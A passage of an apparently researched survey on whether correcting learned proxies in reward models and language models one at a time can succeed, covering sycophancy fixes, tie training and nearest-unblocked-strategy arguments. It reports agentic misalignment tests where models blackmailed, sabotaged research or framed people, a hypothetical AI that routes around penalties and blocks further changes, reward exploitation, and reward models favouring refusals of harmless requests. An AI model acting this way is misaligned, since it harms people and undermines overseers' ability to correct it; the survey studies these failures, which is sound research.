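A clearer sign of a shift comes from a method that George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet used to reweight preference data. With this method, accuracy on one safety test fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal, which led the reward model to favour short refusals of harmless requests. Still, Lamparth and colleagues cannot tell whether the correction strengthened a preference for refusals or removed useful information about length, and nobody trained a language model with the resulting reward model.

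The survey therefore shows that researchers rarely make the necessary measurements, not that substitution is common. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training or selecting answers with at least two different reference models, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy each time. If a correction lowers quality, they also suggest trying weaker versions of it. If one improves quality, the original was too strong, and if none does, the correction probably removed something useful.

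### Prompts and steering against sycophancy

A developer can also try to correct sycophancy in a finished language model without changing its reward. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, built a test in which a model must choose between a well-reasoned answer and a flattering one. They sorted the mistakes into four types:

- **Hedged sycophancy** avoids open disagreement through vague wording.
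- **Tone penalty** means choosing a polite answer over a blunt but better one.
- **Emotional framing** puts reassurance ahead of analysis.
- **Fluency bias** favours polished writing over sound reasoning.

For each model, Pandey and colleagues wrote an instruction aimed at its most common types of mistake, then retested the model on the same 75 questions. Accuracy fell for six models, stayed the same for two and rose for one, excluding three models whose low scores came mainly from answering in the wrong format. For two of the six, the drop was one question.

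Gemma 2 27B had the largest fall, from 93.3% to 61.3%. Pandey and colleagues report each type of mistake as a share of all mistakes, but the number of questions allows the counts to be recovered:

| Gemma 2 27B | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged sycophancy | 3 | 8 |
| Tone penalty | 1 | 15 |
| Emotional framing | 1 | 6 |
| All mistakes | 5 | 29 |

After the instruction, the number of hedged sycophancy mistakes, the most common type at first, more than doubled, even though their share of all mistakes fell from 60% to 28%. All three types in the table became more common, and the model made no fluency-bias mistakes before or after the instruction, so the instruction did general damage rather than trading one bias for another.

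Pandey and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal features while it runs. They derived the direction from the difference between correct and incorrect choices and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with 45 new questions. Reported accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, but the share of mistakes due to hedged sycophancy rose from 26.7% (4 of 15) to 63.6% (7 of 11).

This looks more like a whac-a-mole effect, because one type of mistake became more common while the others became rarer or stayed rare. But the increase is only three questions. Each model also classified its own mistakes, so steering may have changed the labels as well as the choices. Neither experiment used a reward model, and the models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026.

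### Training with ties

Corrections can also target many features at once. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025), Ye, Zheng and Zhang treat verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as related shortcuts. According to Lamparth and colleagues, their method brought the reward's correlation with three measured shortcuts close to zero, but they did not test for shifts to other features.

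Tie training, which Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proposed, does not require the developer to name each unwanted feature. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in other ways. The developer adds ties to the preference data and labels either answer as the winner with equal probability. If m is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, the average loss on a tie is

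−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)].

This is smallest when m is 0, so training pushes the model to reward the two answers equally.

Suppose one answer in a tie is longer and more confident than the other by one unit each, and the model gives these features weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The reward difference is 0.8, and training on the tie reduces both weights. But a single tie constrains only the sum of the weights, so weights of 0.5 and −0.5 would also give a difference of zero. In a second tie, where the longer answer is less confident, those weights would give a difference of 1, and training would correct them. Training on varied ties can therefore reduce reliance on every feature that differs within the pairs, including features the developer has not noticed.

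Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that an individual tie can still increase the total influence of unwanted features, because the model readjusts its other weights to keep fitting the ordinary comparisons. In simulations, they correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. To choose useful ties with little computation, they propose picking those where the current model's rewards for the two equal answers differ most.

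They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two tasks. In one, the model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the building's age, were correlated with quality in training, and these correlations reversed in the test. In the other, the safe answer to a request usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test.

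| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The hotel result shows that ties can counter seven shortcuts without a separate correction for each. However, the table compares two ways of choosing ties, so it does not show how much tie training improves on ordinary preference training. Both tasks also score the model on pairs of given options, so they do not test whether a model trained to seek high rewards would exploit some other feature in answers it writes itself.

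The method depends on knowing which answers are equally good. For the hotels, the researchers could keep the answers equal by changing only irrelevant details. With ordinary answers, someone must judge whether two are equal, and that judgement may contain the same biases as the original preferences. Comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* discuss judges who can tell only whether an answer looks good after careful inspection. Ties chosen by such judges would reduce the reward for answers that look good only at a glance, but could not correct flaws that careful inspection misses.

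## The case for and against patching learned proxies one at a time

A learned proxy is something measurable that a trained system pursues or rewards in place of what its designers wanted. A reward model that favours long answers, for example, uses length as a proxy for quality. Developers often notice a proxy only after training, correct it, and later find another. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this cycle is unavoidable when a reward comes from human judgements and nothing can verify the answers directly. If proxies behave like shortcuts in image classifiers, each correction could make the system rely more on another proxy, and developers might never finish correcting them.

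The argument that patching will fail has four premises:

1. Developers never have a complete list of a system's unwanted proxies.
2. Correcting one proxy leaves the unlisted ones in place.
3. The correction makes at least one of the others do more harm.
4. No number of corrections reduces the remaining harm to an acceptable level.

Without the last premise, a whac-a-mole effect could be temporary. When Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds, covering either shortcut alone caused new errors, but covering both raised accuracy above 98% in every group.

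### Incomplete lists

There is good evidence that lists of proxies are incomplete. Researchers used ImageNet for more than a decade before anyone reported the carton watermark. Preference data have a similar problem because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, many different reward functions fit the same human comparisons, however many a developer collects. An unwanted feature can therefore be indistinguishable from one people value.

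Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives a more general reason in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an undated entry on the AI alignment website Arbital. The single word "poisonous" describes an extremely complicated set of molecules. In the same way, "do this, but not in some strange and worthless way" sounds simple to people because they already know what they consider worthless. A system with that knowledge would need only the one instruction, but a system without it would need a very long list of exclusions, and a set of labelled bad examples is unlikely to cover them all.

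An incomplete list does little harm if the missing proxies are weak. In Alavi's linear model, a developer who always corrects the cue with the largest effect on the model's score will correct the shortcuts from strongest to weakest. In simulations with limited data, this procedure recovered this order in 94% to 98% of cases, but it can rank only the cues that someone has thought to test.

Alavi also derives an upper limit on a model's error rate when the tested cues change. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, it is

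error on ordinary data + (share of accepted edits that change the prediction) / (1 − highest plausible share of bad edits).

If these values are 2%, 3% and 10%, the limit is 2% + 3%/0.9, or about 5.3%. With several kinds of edit, the developer uses the one with the largest second term. The limit held in all 200 simulations, but it does not cover untested cues.

A blind trial could show how much an incomplete list of proxies matters. One team would train a model with twenty unwanted proxies of known strength, and other teams would search for them without knowing what they were. Developers who patch the proxies they find could tolerate an incomplete list if the searchers missed only weak proxies, but not if they often missed strong ones.

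### Corrections that fix only the tested case

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that a correction can be narrow. The researchers, from Claude's developer Anthropic, studied a failure called agentic misalignment. In three fictional scenarios, they gave an AI agent a strong goal and a chance to achieve it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

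Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious patch, which was to train on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. They used about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined the unethical option, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

Next, they improved the responses. They gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be honest and to work within society's rules. They removed those instructions before training. The new responses more often explained the ethical reasons for a choice instead of ignoring the unethical option.

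| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the tests eventually reduced misbehaviour on the tests themselves, but not in a separate automated audit. A low misbehaviour score on the tests was therefore no longer good evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations, although the two models differ in other ways too.

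In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, writes more generally that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement by researchers who study the models' internal workings, not the result of a single experiment.

These findings support the idea that corrections can leave other problems in place, as several did in language inference. They do not show that the corrections made those problems worse.

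### Training that carries over

The last row of the table is the main evidence against treating all corrections as narrow. In the advice data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant discusses what to do, whereas in the tests the AI faces the dilemma itself and can use tools to act on its decision. Training on the advice data still matched the best result from training on test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated audit.

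Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice from sections of Claude's constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Claude wrote a response, then revised it with the relevant section in view. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal, even with the same subject matter. The rate of unethical actions was about 1% with the revision and 19% without it.

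Two other kinds of training also helped:

- **Documents and stories.** Training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another experiment. The stories were not written to resemble the tests.
- **More varied settings.** Adding descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training brought a small but significant improvement. The model never needed the tools.

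Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the same three scenarios, so the advice data may have come out best partly by luck. The separate audit is a better check, but it covers a limited set of failures. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports similar results with a different method. The researchers rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the training domains. The gains persisted when prompts pushed the model to misbehave.

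The size of this effect seems to depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suggest that their synthetic training data were not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

Both sides therefore accept that training can carry over from one failure to others, but they disagree about how often it does. Kutasov and colleagues consider a direct patch sensible for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). They object to it when the failure is a symptom of a broader problem. To find out how often each approach works, one group could develop corrections while another kept a large set of different failures secret. If the corrections regularly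 reduced the secret failures across several model families, the premise that corrections leave other proxies in place would be false in practice.

*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, calls the available tools for controlling generalisation very crude, but estimates only a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. This is a guess about the whole field, so it does not show how well patching works.

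### Whether the other proxies get worse

The evidence that patching one shortcut makes others worse is less consistent than the evidence that a patch fixes only the shortcut it targets. Covering one shortcut has raised errors from others in many classifiers, but often because the model lost a cue that had been offsetting those errors. In the length-penalty experiment, a language model gave shorter but less accurate answers, though it is unclear whether the reward for confidence caused the drop in accuracy.

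Work on automated corrections could provide a much better test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop fixes for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents worked on one failure at a time and largely preserved the model's general abilities. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

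For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model had started at 60% on such a test, the agents would have raised its score to 94% and the human researchers to 68%.

These results show that a patch can work far beyond the examples used to develop it. To test for a whac-a-mole effect, researchers could measure how each fix affects all ten failures, which would give ten intended effects and 90 side effects. The premise that patching does active harm would be right for these failures if fixing one consistently worsened related ones, and wrong if the side effects were mostly neutral or beneficial. Repeating the same training without a fix would show how much the scores vary by chance.

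### Nearest unblocked strategy

Patching could also fail without strengthening any other proxy, because a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal may find a new way whenever developers block an old one. Yudkowsky calls this "nearest unblocked strategy".

In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for doing that. The AI then turns to cocaine, and after the programmers prohibit a list of drugs, it turns to inventing one not on the list.

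The programmers next penalise the AI for forcing any drug on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to, and later to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each new penalty works until the AI can think of another option. Eventually it becomes capable enough to prevent further changes and considers altering people's brains so they produce their own opiates.

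In symbols, the AI's goal at round i is a function Uᵢ, and the option that scores highest is Xᵢ. If people object to Xᵢ, they subtract a penalty Pᵢ:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.

The best option under Uᵢ₊₁ may look acceptable at first. But when the AI gains new options, the best one may be a version of Xᵢ changed just enough to avoid the penalty.

Yudkowsky lists three conditions for this pattern. The system must search for options that satisfy some criterion, the range of options must be too complicated for people to describe fully, and the system must lack an exact definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer can check every square and confirm that none is a close substitute for the centre. Chess is too complicated to check this way, but programmers can define winning exactly, so nobody needs to keep patching how the program evaluates positions.

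Similarly, when a law bans a profitable practice, some businesses switch to the closest legal one. Yudkowsky uses this as an illustration but acknowledges that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms.

A commenter named Paul replied that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises a goal with ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed from the start. Paul saw the problem as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement might be about whether advanced systems will search for the best option, and expected that Paul's preferred designs would eventually do so.

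Developers use penalties of this kind, such as the length penalty, when training language models. But they usually also penalise moving away from the reference model, which restricts the search, so current systems only partly match Yudkowsky's example.

### How quickly patches must work

Whether such a process ends depends on how much each patch excludes and how quickly new options appear. Suppose N harmful options score higher than the best acceptable one. A patch excludes a share c of them, and the system's growing abilities then multiply the remaining number by g. After one cycle, the number is

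N × (1 − c) × g.

The expected number of harmful options falls only if c, the fraction that each patch excludes, is greater than 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which the number of options grows between patches. Each patch must exclude more than half of the options if their number doubles, and more than 90% if it grows tenfold. If there are 1,000 harmful options at first, each patch excludes 90% of them, and the number left doubles after each patch, the expected number falls below one after five cycles.

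A ban on forcing any drug on people excludes many more options than a ban on heroin, so evidence that training carries over is evidence for a larger c. Faster patching also helps, because the system gains fewer abilities between patches. The automated researchers trained each model for about 30 minutes, which suggests that patching a known type of failure could become very quick, though developers still have to notice the failure first.

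Yudkowsky recommends avoiding this race by allowing an AI only approved types of action, instead of allowing everything except a list of prohibited actions. This blocks unlisted harmful actions by default, but also good strategies that nobody has approved.

Testing a sequence of corrections would be more informative than testing a single length penalty, as has been done so far. Researchers could train a language model, penalise its worst new habit and retrain it, repeating this ten times while independent judges measured the true quality of its answers. They could then do the same with more capable models. If quality rose and each new habit did less harm than the last, patching would be converging. If equally harmful habits kept appearing, or if more capable models needed ever more patches, the results would support Yudkowsky's view.

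### When patching can stop

Correcting shortcuts one at a time can be enough in Alavi's linear model, contrary to the premise that no number of corrections is. Each complete correction raises worst-group accuracy or leaves it unchanged, and a developer can stop once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

A developer can also reach that point by strengthening the core feature. In the model, raising the core feature's accuracy from 90% to 99% increases the number of shortcuts it can outweigh from five to eleven, if each shortcut is right 60% of the time. This has the same effect as removing six shortcuts, but the developer doesn't have to identify any of them. Training on ethical reasoning may work similarly, by strengthening the behaviour developers want instead of suppressing particular failures. However, Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their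 methods work.

These results assume a fixed set of cues, each with a limited effect, but a system trained to maximise a reward can change how strongly a cue appears. Suppose the reward is a quality score from 0 to 10 plus 0.1 points per emoji. If answers contain at most five emojis, the emojis add no more than half a point, so the reward depends mostly on quality. An answer with 200 emojis gains 20 points, which is more than the largest possible difference in quality.

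A penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model limits how often the trained model gives answers that exploit an unpatched feature. Suppose the reference model gives such answers one time in a million, and they score 20 points higher than the rest. The trained model gives them almost every time when β is 1, and about 2% of the time when β is 2. A stronger penalty therefore limits the damage from an unpatched feature, but it also limits intended improvements.

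Developers still need to test the trained model after correcting many features together. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such corrections face the same problem as single ones if developers check them only on a fixed set of answers. A developer could instead train against the patched reward with several values of the penalty weight β and measure true quality each time. If quality kept rising as the penalty weakened, the intended feature would still outweigh the rest over that range. A fall in quality would show that the model had begun to exploit something the patches missed.

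### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

Patching an optimiser is harder than patching a classifier because an optimiser can search for other ways to pursue its goal. The difference between a cue and a goal could make patching either harder or easier, since a classifier's cue contributes evidence for one label, while a goal can lead to different actions in different situations. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI's proxy is happiness throughout, and the programmers block ways of pursuing it but never correct the proxy.

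On the other hand, correcting a goal could remove many harmful actions at once, whereas each independent cue needs its own correction. The success of the advice data suggests that harmful actions sometimes share a cause in this way. However, Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude's training, as most of the safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters often do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research-sabotage test when the AI had a different name.

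If that explanation is correct, the remedy taught the model how to act in a new kind of situation rather than removing a hidden goal. Researchers could examine goals more directly by training a model to have a known unwanted goal, then correcting half of the harmful behaviours it causes. If the uncorrected behaviours also became rarer, the corrections would have affected the goal itself. If they stayed as common or became more common, the corrections would only have blocked some ways of pursuing it.

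Large models also gain detailed knowledge of honesty, harm and people's intentions from pretraining, so a few examples may be enough to connect a correction to a much broader concept. Classifiers in whac-a-mole studies often lack this advantage. Many of the clearest whac-a-mole results come from smaller image networks, BERT and artificial tasks in which the core feature was hard to learn. In natural language inference, switching to a stronger model helped about as much as the best correction, with no obvious trade-off between shortcuts.

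Greater capability could also make patching less effective, because a more capable system can find more ways around a restriction. The advantage of broad training may not survive a flawed reward either. Kutasov and colleagues found that their gains persisted through further reinforcement learning, but this further training rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in environments that encourage it.

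Researchers could test both effects of scale in one experiment. They would give models of several sizes the same broad training, then train them on tasks with a known flaw in the reward. They would then correct that flaw and continue training with other flaws still in place. If larger models exploited the remaining flaws less, the effect of better understanding would outweigh the effect of better search. If larger models exploited them more, evidence from small classifiers would overstate how well patching works in larger models.
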